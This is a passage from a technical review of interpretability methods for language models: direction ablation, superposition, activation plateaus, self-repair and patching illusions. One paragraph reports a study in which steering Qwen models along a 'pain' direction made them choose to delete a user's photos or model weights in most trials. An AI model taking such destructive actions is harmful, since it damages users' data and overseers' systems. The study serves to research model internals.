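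The new features may also be closely related to old ones. Suppose a narrow model has one feature for legal text, and a wider model has separate features for contracts, statutes and court rulings. If these have similar directions, removing one still damages the others despite the extra width.

Depth usually increases with width. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in DeepMind's Chinchilla models grows as m to the power 2.52, where m is the width. This number is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, so doubling the width corresponds to about 43 per cent more layers. Extra layers after an ablation provide more opportunities to restore what was lost, but also to amplify errors. Ablating every layer also takes more interventions in a deeper model.

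A wide model may also use only part of its width. Suppose all the features are spread evenly over an r-dimensional part of the stream. Removing a random direction from the whole stream still takes 1/m from the average feature, but removing a direction inside the used part takes 1/r. In a model of width 8,192 that used only 400 dimensions, the losses would be 0.012 and 0.25 per cent. Fitted directions tend to lie in the used part because experimenters calculate them from differences between activations. If r stayed at 400 as the stream became wider, random controls would do less and less damage, while a fitted ablation would do as much as before.

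Training settings can change the amount of superposition at a fixed width. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, toy networks trained with strong weight decay represented only about as many features as they had dimensions, while those trained with weak or negative weight decay represented nearly all the features. Models of different widths from different developers may therefore differ in superposition because of their training settings as well as their widths.

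Larger models are usually better at the tasks researchers use to measure damage. If a wider model scores the right answer above the alternatives by a larger margin, removing a subspace could reduce its accuracy less than a narrower model's, even if the ablation damages the features of both equally.

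## How much small perturbation a trained model tolerates

A feature that loses 1 per cent of its squared length produces a reading of 0.99 instead of 1. If the component that reads it gives the same output for both values, the model's behaviour stays the same. A network that computes with overlapping features probably needs components like this, because interference disturbs its readings on every input, even without an ablation.

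### Why overlapping features need error correction

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute logical functions of yes-or-no features, such as whether two particular features are both active. Only a few features are active on any input, and the network stores them in superposition. A linear readout must return each feature's value to within a small error on every input.

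Each layer's input already contains some error, which the layer can amplify. If the error doubled at every layer, an initial error of 0.01 would exceed 0.5 after six layers, and active features would look the same as inactive ones. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correcting layer between the computing layers. They prove that in a network of width m, a correcting layer can take features with interference of about 1/√m, the typical overlap of two random directions, and return them with much less. Alternating the two kinds of layer lets the network run a deep circuit with about m^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

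A simple correcting function for one feature is

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

The function returns 0 for readings below 0.25 and 1 for readings above 0.75, and rises with a slope of 2 in between. It uses two neurons per feature. A network in superposition has more features than neurons, so its features have to share neurons instead.

This kind of correction should make the network react to smaller perturbations along a feature's direction than along a random one. A perturbation of length r along a feature's direction changes that feature's reading by r. In a random direction, a perturbation of the same length changes each reading by only about r/√m, so most readings stay on the flat parts of the function.

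The proofs show that a network can work this way, but not that trained networks do. Hänni and colleagues note that real features may take more than two values and that some may not be sparse.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested both predictions on GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 10-token pieces of web text, changed the input to the second layer in the residual stream at the last token position, and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. In one version, they rotated the activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, so the angle measured the size of the perturbation.

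Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This flat region has been called an activation plateau. Rotating an artificial activation, drawn at random with the mean and covariance of real ones, began to change the output immediately.

The direction also mattered. Rotating a real activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating it towards an artificial one. The difference between two real activations probably involves a few hundred features, so it only roughly approximates a feature direction. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space had much less effect than directions matching the covariance of real activations, and the researchers stopped using the uniform ones as a baseline. The random subspaces in most ablation controls are also drawn uniformly.

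Heimersheim and Mendel warned that there might be trivial explanations. The first result could simply mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it never encounters.

In a follow-up, *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, moved gradually from one activation to the other in GPT-2 Large, and measured the effect at later layers. For some pairs the output hardly changed at first, forming a plateau, and then switched abruptly, while for others it changed steadily. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter. They disappeared when the MLP outputs were held fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect, and they persisted in a version of the model without layer normalisation. This pattern would appear if successive MLPs gradually removed small perturbations, but other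 nonlinear computations might also produce it.

### Feature directions against their mixtures

A direction can have a large effect for many reasons, so high sensitivity along it is weak evidence of feature-specific error correction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore compares pairs of candidate feature directions with mixtures of the same two directions. If the network corrects errors feature by feature, a perturbation along a mixture should have to be larger to have the same effect, because each feature receives only part of it.

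They tested six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one from each of the Llama, Gemma, Yi, Mistral, Qwen and Aya families. In the standard set-up, they rotated the activation at layer 2 at the last token of each of 30 short texts, then measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set this threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

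Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions, which the researchers first made perpendicular, and let α(φ) be the angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and mixing the directions gives no extra protection once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. At higher p, mixtures need larger perturbations. In the limit of large p, each direction has its own threshold, unaffected by the other.

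With an exponent of 2, the network's response depends on a weighted sum of squared overlaps between the perturbation and the feature directions, so it can't single out more features than there are dimensions. If n features form a tight frame in m dimensions and have equal weights, that sum is n/m times the perturbation's squared length, whatever the perturbation's direction. The network would then be no more sensitive to feature directions than to any others.

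Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried three kinds of candidate feature direction. The first were contrastive directions, which are differences of means over matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The second kind came from MELBO, a method that searches without labelled examples for directions with a large downstream effect. The third kind came from the most active features of a sparse autoencoder.

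The controls were the directions of greatest variance (principal components), uniformly random directions, and averages of differences between randomly paired activations. The last control is the strictest because its directions come from real activations in the same way as the contrastive ones but have no shared concept.

| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
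| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The contrastive result held in all six models, and with other layers, texts, thresholds and measures of the response. Mean exponents ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval overlaps those of the controls.

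The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture breaks the plateau when sin α is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times its value for either direction alone. At p = 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, this is an increase of 4.6 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the thresholds were fully independent. Individual directions differed in sensitivity by far more, up to a factor of about 70 on one measure.

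Imprecise directions may explain part of the small effect. In a toy denoising network with known features and 1,024 neurons, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim are cautious about these values because the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

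They also discuss two rival explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness, acquired in training, that is unrelated to interference. Or real activations might lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and the network might map small departures back to that surface without treating individual features specially. Either explanation would still have to account for the difference between contrastive and control directions. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to show that a direction is a feature.

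### A projection as a perturbation

An ablation also rotates the activation, by an angle θ that depends on the input:

sin θ = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

If a direction holds none of the activation on some input, removing it changes nothing. A random subspace holds about k/m of the squared norm, which gives these typical angles:

| Width m | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7° | 21° | 45° |
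| 128 | 5° | 14° | 30° |
| 768 | 2° | 6° | 12° |
| 4,096 | 0.9° | 2.5° | 5° |

Almost all of these angles are well below the 40 degrees that GPT-2 small tolerated, but that figure isn't a general safe limit. Removing 256 random directions from Pythia-160M, which has the same width as GPT-2 small, corresponds to about 35 degrees, and in Jiang's experiments the model lost 42 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on bracket depth. Jiang's ablation also differed from the plateau tests, which changed one position and kept the activation's length constant.

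The following calculation is hypothetical. Suppose a network applies the correcting function g to every reading, and an experimenter removes one feature's direction at a single layer. Three other features overlap with it by −0.1, −0.6 and −0.75. Negative overlaps like these do little harm in the intact network if the features never occur together. On each input, one of the three is active alone, with value 1. The removal lowers its reading by the square of its overlap, and the next layers then correct the reading.

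| Overlap with the removed direction | Rotation | Reading after removal | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6° | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.6 | 37° | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.75 | 49° | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 |

The weakly overlapping feature stays on the plateau. The feature with an overlap of −0.6 leaves it but recovers after two corrections. The closest neighbour falls below the midpoint of 0.5, and the corrections then push its reading to zero. Error correction can therefore hide a small loss or turn a partial loss into a complete one.

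With the same function, a narrow stream leaves little margin. Removing 32 random dimensions at width 128 lowers the average feature's reading from 1 to 0.75, which is the edge of the plateau. Any interference that lowers the reading further would push it off the plateau.

Repeated removal is a harder test than any of the plateau experiments, which disturbed one layer at a time. In a network where each layer writes its features afresh, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the feature with an overlap of −0.6 recovers from a single removal. If the direction were removed before every correction, the feature's successive readings would be 0.64, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.09, and the next correction would return zero. A transformer might do better, because its layers add to what remains in the stream. But tolerance to one small rotation is weak evidence of tolerance to ablation at every layer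 or at high rank.

### When later layers make up the loss

An ablation can also look harmless because later components change their outputs in a way that compensates for what was removed, which researchers call self-repair. This differs from the tolerance described above, in which those outputs stay nearly the same.

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary", largely because three attention heads write the right name to the residual stream. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three heads changes the score margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

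Gong and colleagues developed a way to find such backups. They measure the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main heads and held the heads they had identified at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply, which shows that the change in those heads' outputs had been sustaining the behaviour.

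Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation already occurs before anything is removed. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the margin between the answers. They then varied those neurons' activations between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. This opposition reduces the signal in the intact model. It disappears when an experimenter removes the signal, so the total effect of the removal is smaller than the signal's own contribution.

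Their account also shows why setting a value to zero may not remove information neutrally. Suppose the reading along a direction is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. Projection sets both readings to 0, which is further from the true reading than a normal false statement's is. Later components then respond to an exaggerated signal rather than a missing one. Keeping the mean, as LEACE does, avoids this in a balanced set of statements. Ahmad and colleagues studied only this one kind of question in the four larger models, though seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the same pattern.

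In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote, with typical cosines between −0.15 and −0.3. Doubling a layer's output strengthened the opposition. Removing the output sometimes made the next layer write part of what was missing, mostly in early layers. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. Ablating a direction that the next layer would have cancelled anyway may have little effect, even without repair.

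Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in an unusual state, and that the reversal may come from a separate repair mechanism. They also found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first measured activation plateaus. The opposition and the plateaus therefore probably have at least partly different causes.

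Self-repair doesn't always happen. *Is One Layer Enough?*, a 2026 study of models that make predictions from tables, removed a layer and compared predictions read out just after that point in the network with the final predictions. Some large initial losses had almost disappeared by the final prediction, but in one model the losses from removing early layers typically had not.

These experiments removed or altered neurons, heads and layers, not subspaces of the residual stream, so it remains uncertain how much later components repair after a projection. The closest case is Wang and Reid's looped model Ouro, whose later loops apparently rebuilt one missing direction but not ten. A more direct test would hold the later components at their original outputs after a projection, as Gong and colleagues did after removing heads. If behaviour then got worse, those components had been compensating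 for the loss; otherwise, self-repair could not explain why the ablation looked harmless.

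## What removing a direction shows about its meaning

After a successful ablation, researchers often call the removed direction "the French direction" or "the honesty direction". Such a label combines four claims: a probe can read the concept from the direction, the model uses the direction, the concept is absent once the direction is removed, and the direction carries nothing else. Some of these claims can be true of a direction while others are false.

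### Four claims and the evidence for each

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels:

- **L1, representation.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a predictor that doesn't use them.
- **L2, accessibility.** A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear probe, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy.
- **L3, identification.** A method recovers the feature direction w_i itself, up to sign and scale.
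- **L4, functional substitution.** Replacing the activation with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
- **L5, causal deployment.** Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
- **L6, mechanistic faithfulness.** The explanation predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to fit it.

A higher level doesn't always imply the lower ones, and evidence for one level may not settle whether the adjacent ones hold. For example, a probe can recover a feature's value even if no one has identified the direction along which the model writes it.

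| Claim about the direction | Level | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read C from it | L1, L2 | Score a probe restricted to the direction on new inputs |
| The model uses it | L5 | Remove it or change its value, and compare with matched controls |
| C is absent once it is gone | L1 or L2 should now fail | Train new probes on the ablated activations |
| It carries nothing but C | None exactly; L3 is closest | Measure many other features before and after removal |

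Identification isn't enough for the last claim, because with superposition removing even the exact direction w_i damages other features.

A plausible label is weak evidence for any of the claims, because even random directions usually seem meaningful to a reader who sees only their top examples. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that scored highest along various directions in BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for BERT's own coordinates and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

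### Effects that come from a neighbouring feature

A small overlap can account for a whole effect, as an example from the same survey shows. Chanin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B to study how the model identifies the first letter of a word. One autoencoder direction responded specifically to the token "short". Removing it at that token lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average wrong letter's, by more than 6. No other autoencoder direction had an effect as large as 0.5.

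The direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for words that begin with S. When the researchers projected the probe's direction out of it, removing what was left had no effect, so about 1.4 per cent of the direction's squared length was responsible for the original result. An experimenter who trusted the direction's label might instead have concluded that the model spells "short" by recognising the whole word.

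The same test works for any neighbour that the experimenter can name and estimate. In the French and dog example, removing the French direction stopped a dog-detecting component from responding, even on English texts. Removing only the part of the French direction that is perpendicular to the dog direction leaves the dog reading on those texts at 1, and the component still responds, so the original effect must have come from the overlap with the dog feature.

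Running the ablation on inputs without C is an easier check. If C has a value of zero on those inputs, losing it can't change the model's behaviour on them. The check doesn't work if the model represents C's absence with a negative value, because the ablation then removes information from inputs both with and without C.

### Copies outside the removed subspace

Jiang's refit results show that a property can remain readable after the direction a probe used to detect it is removed. A claim that C is absent therefore needs to specify a location and a type of probe. For example, "No linear probe could read tense from layer 8 at the last token" is testable, but it leaves open whether a nonlinear component could read tense there or a later attention head could copy it from an earlier token.

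A new probe may detect French after the direction is removed even if the model stored no second copy of it. If most French texts in the training data mention Paris, the probe can predict French from the Paris feature. Testing the probe on texts in which French and mentions of Paris are independent distinguishes the two cases, because its accuracy will fall to chance if it relied on Paris but not if it found another representation of French.

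### Several directions with the same effect

Behaviour may not single out one direction even when the effect is real. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for steering. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's next-token scores with respect to the stream. For a small steering strength α,

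scores(h + αv) ≈ scores(h) + αJv.

If some nonzero vector v_0 satisfies Jv_0 = 0, then J(v + βv_0) = Jv for every number β, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect as v and no behavioural test can distinguish them.

The proof assumes that the model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, which justifies the linear approximation. It also assumes that the prompts vary enough for different values of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that J has a rank of at least 1, so that steering can affect the output.

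A suitable v_0 exists only if J has rank below the stream's width m, which these assumptions don't guarantee. J can have full rank when the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the effective rank is lower, which would make the equivalence approximate. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v_0 has to be inert on every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the inert space by counting the dimensions along which activations varied over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 such dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But a direction along which activations never vary could still have a large effect if something moved the stream along it. They acknowledge that they did not directly verify that the inert space coincides with the space in which activations don't vary.

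Their behavioural tests used five traits, including formality and sentiment. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector to it, and compared the two versions on 100 new prompts, using classifiers to score the outputs. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. In another test with 50 perpendicular vectors per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2. The difference reached about 0.7 for two traits on one set of prompts, which they attribute to the classifiers.

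The cosines between v and the direction of greatest variance in the same activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either one gave trait scores within 0.27 standard deviations of each other. This is hard to interpret without the unsteered scores, because two vectors that both barely changed a trait would also produce similar scores.

The next-token scores don't support exact equivalence. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v shifted Qwen's scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering with v did, and Llama's 54 to 84 per cent as much. A vector with Jv_0 = 0 would have barely shifted them.

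Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio, the shift from adding the perpendicular vector divided by the distance between the results of steering with v and with a random vector. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. A linear model equally sensitive to every direction would give 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. This is close to Qwen's ratios, which were between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiments show that several vectors can look alike to a trait classifier, which limits interpretation, but they don't show that the model's outputs were the same.

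The argument also changes when it moves from steering to ablation. Suppose v and v_0 are perpendicular unit vectors, Jv_0 = 0, and v′ = (v + v_0)/√2. To first order, removing v changes the scores by −(h·v)Jv, while removing v′ changes them by

−½(h·v + h·v_0)Jv.

The extra term appears because an ablation subtracts the stream's component along the removed direction, and for v′, the mixture of v and v_0, that component depends partly on h·v_0. If h·v_0 is always zero, removing v′ has half the effect of removing v. If h·v is always zero and h·v_0 tracks the concept, removing v or v_0 alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing v′ changes it.

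### A pathway that is normally dormant

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found this kind of mixture in activation patching experiments. To patch along a unit vector v, a researcher runs the model on one input and replaces the component of its activation along v with the component from another input. If the model then behaves as it would on the other input, the researcher usually concludes that v carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

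Their small example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h_2 + h_3. The units have different roles:

- h_1 tracks x, but nothing reads it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected.
- h_2 is always zero, but the output would change if it were not. This direction is dormant.
- h_3 carries x to the output.

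The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) is an equal mixture of h_1 and h_2. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change h_3. The variation came from h_1, and the patch carried it into h_2, which affects the output.

The same thing happens with ablation, as the definitions show for an input of 1.

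| Removed | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h_1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h_2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The mixture of h_1 and h_2 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Both h_1 and h_2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h_3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Removing the mixture has exactly the same effect on the output as removing h_3, but two checks distinguish the two cases. A new probe can still read x after the mixture is removed, and removing a larger subspace that contains the mixture does no harm. If removing more of the stream makes the damage disappear, the smaller removal must have created a disturbance that isn't part of the normal computation.

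Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John at the store. The model uses the position of the repeated name to avoid predicting that name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position to the residual stream, and heads in later layers read it. The layer-8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task.

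Distributed alignment search finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. Patching a direction it found among the MLP's 3,072 neurons reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but replacing all 3,072 values increased the preference by 8 per cent. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Patching only the part of the direction that does affect the output reduced the preference by 13.5 per cent.

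By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, which means the model usually switched to the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent after the disconnected part was removed in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. This is probably because many components read the stream, which leaves fewer directions disconnected from all of them.

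A wider residual stream may make the problem more common, even though it reduces collateral loss, because it has more unused space than a narrow stream full of features. For example, if a model of width 8,192 uses only 400 dimensions for a task, thousands of others could contain dormant directions.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the effect as an ordinary fact about distributed representations. Activations vary along many directions that the next matrix partly ignores, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a faithful representation should avoid those directions.

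They support this with the three-unit network, where the true direction is h_3. Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and the rest is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remaining part raises it only to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full change. By the test that Makelov and colleagues apply to GPT-2, the true direction would count as an illusion.

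This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length of 0.45. The same arithmetic gives the mixture of h_1 and h_2 40 per cent of its effect, so it would look more genuine than h_3. Rescaling the part to length 1 gives the full output of 5 for both directions, not the larger drop that Wu and colleagues expect. The network has a single output, so copying the value along the one direction that affects it copies the whole answer. Their conclusion still holds, because neither version of the test singles out h_3. In GPT-2 the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test is less trivial there.

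The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's predictions, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that Makelov and colleagues' measure would treat a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50 per cent, even though the prediction is unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components with the same job, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters because three like it would reverse the prediction.

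Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, is weaker because they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the second fact's answer, and recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

They agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream changed about 70 per cent of predictions as intended, compared with about 4 per cent for the MLP direction.

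Much of the rest of the dispute is about what an explanation should cover. Makelov and colleagues want to know which variables the model uses on ordinary inputs, and a pathway that only an intervention activates doesn't answer that question. Wu and colleagues also count latent causal structure as a discovery. The warning from Makelov and colleagues still applies when the goal is to learn what a removed direction meant to the intact model. They concede that the distinction between true and illusory directions is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

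### The case for a functional reading

Ablating a direction can reveal something about its function even if the direction also carries parts of other features. It is useful to know that removing the direction suppresses a behaviour and that comparable removals do not.

The way an experimenter finds the direction affects how surprising the result is. Distributed alignment search selects a direction for its effect on behaviour, so an effect on the training examples is no surprise. A difference of means uses only the labels, so a specific effect on behaviour is a prediction that could have failed. The difference of means also largely avoids dormant directions, because activations barely vary along them. In the three-unit network, it returns (0.71, 0, 0.71). Removing that direction sets every hidden state to zero, which leaves nothing for a new probe to read. Probes fitted to rescaled activations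 are more likely to pick up dormant directions, since they can put a lot of weight on coordinates that hardly vary.

The study of clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B, *From Behavior to Mechanism*, meets several of these conditions. The directions fitted on the two halves of its prompts had a cosine of 0.82, compared with about 0.01 for two typical random directions at width 8,192, and each suppressed the behaviour on the other half. These results are unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But both directions could still reflect another feature that accompanies clarifying questions in both halves, since it would tilt them the same way.

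Repeated fits can also recover a subspace more consistently than the directions within it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts. Many individual directions did not reappear across runs, but those unstable directions lay in subspaces that did. If repeated fits of a concept give different directions, comparing the subspaces they span may still show agreement.

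Other explanations are less plausible when a direction also works on new kinds of input. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) fitted directions for descriptions of pain in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They contrasted pain with fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral statements, using one dataset built from rigid templates and another from natural sentences. On held-out sentences, the directions ranked a pain sentence above a control 85 to 94 per cent of the time with templates and 91 to 100 per cent with natural language.

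They then tested the directions on material they had not used for fitting. Descriptions of injuries without pain scored well below descriptions of pain but above all the other controls, so the directions also carry some information about injury. The directions also overlapped moderately with directions for sadness. They therefore don't meet the standard of carrying nothing but C.

The effects of steering were nevertheless fairly specific. Qwen 2.5 models steered with the pain direction chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. Random and fear directions of the same length produced far fewer such choices. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 69 per cent of factual questions correctly with steering and 68.5 per cent without.

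The steered models' behaviour also suggests a different label for the direction. They chose harmful buttons even when they got nothing in return, whereas a state that functioned like pain might lead a model to act to end it. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction seems to disrupt harm avoidance more than it motivates escape. Their steering experiments show what the direction can do when a researcher adds it. Ablation would test whether the unsteered models rely on it.

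### A hypothetical removal of rank 2

The following case is hypothetical, and its measurements are invented. A four-layer transformer of width 128 chooses between the past, present and future forms of a verb with 94 per cent accuracy. An experimenter fits a linear probe for tense to the output of layer 2. Because the probe separates three tenses, it gives two independent directions. Projecting them out at every position lowers accuracy to 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

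Removing a random subspace of rank 2 removes an average of 1.6 per cent of a feature's squared length, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. When the experimenter removes 500 such subspaces separately, accuracy never falls below 91 per cent. Accuracy falls further in two stricter controls, to 89 per cent after removing a subspace with as much variance as the fitted one, and to 90 per cent after removing one fitted to grammatical person, which also has three values. General disturbance might therefore explain about 5 of the 36 points of accuracy lost when the fitted subspace is removed.

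A linear probe refitted to the ablated activations predicts tense with 35 per cent accuracy, and a small neural network reaches 41 per cent. The test texts contain equal numbers of each tense for every topic, so the probes can't infer tense from topic. Linear probes can no longer read tense at this layer, but a little nonlinear information about it remains.

To check for damage to unrelated features, the experimenter draws 40 at random from a long list made before the ablation and measures each with a fixed readout, since the model's later layers are fixed too. The experimenter records the largest loss among the 40 for each random subspace and flags a feature only if its loss exceeds 95 per cent of those maximums, because testing each feature at the 5 per cent level would produce about two false alarms. Narrative style and mentions of dates exceed this threshold. Even if no feature had exceeded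 it, up to about 7 per cent of the features on the list could have suffered such damage without appearing in the sample.

The last step uses SPLICE to remove tense while preserving the residual stream's covariance with narrative style and dates. This raises accuracy from 58 to 63 per cent, so damage to these two features explains little of the original drop in accuracy. However, SPLICE can't preserve the part of narrative style that tense predicts, and losing that part could still contribute to the drop.

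Other results would have justified different conclusions.

| Result | Strongest justified sentence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy barely falls, and new probes still read tense | The model can choose verb forms without the part of the stream that the first probe used. |
| Accuracy barely falls, and new probes stay at chance | The model can choose verb forms without any tense information that these probes can read at layer 2, though later layers may restore it. |
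| Accuracy falls as much after the control removals | Verb choice is sensitive to disturbances of this size at layer 2. |
| Accuracy falls much more than in the controls, and new probes still read tense | Verb choice depends on something in this subspace, and tense is also readable outside it. |
| Accuracy falls much more, linear probes fail, and sparing the two features restores it | Damage to narrative style or dates explains most of the loss, so the ablation gives little evidence that the model uses tense. |
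| Accuracy falls much more, linear probes fail, and sparing the two features barely helps | Removing linearly readable tense information at layer 2 impairs verb choice, and damage to these two features does not explain most of the loss. |

The invented measurements match the last row. They rule out the claim that the subspace carries only tense, because two other features lost more than they would have by chance. They don't show that the model uses the subspace to choose a tense. To test that, the experimenter could copy the two coordinates from a past-tense text into a present-tense one. If the model then chose the past form, including in types of sentence not used to fit the probe, the experimenter would be justified in writing "this subspace controls the tense of the verb the model chooses".
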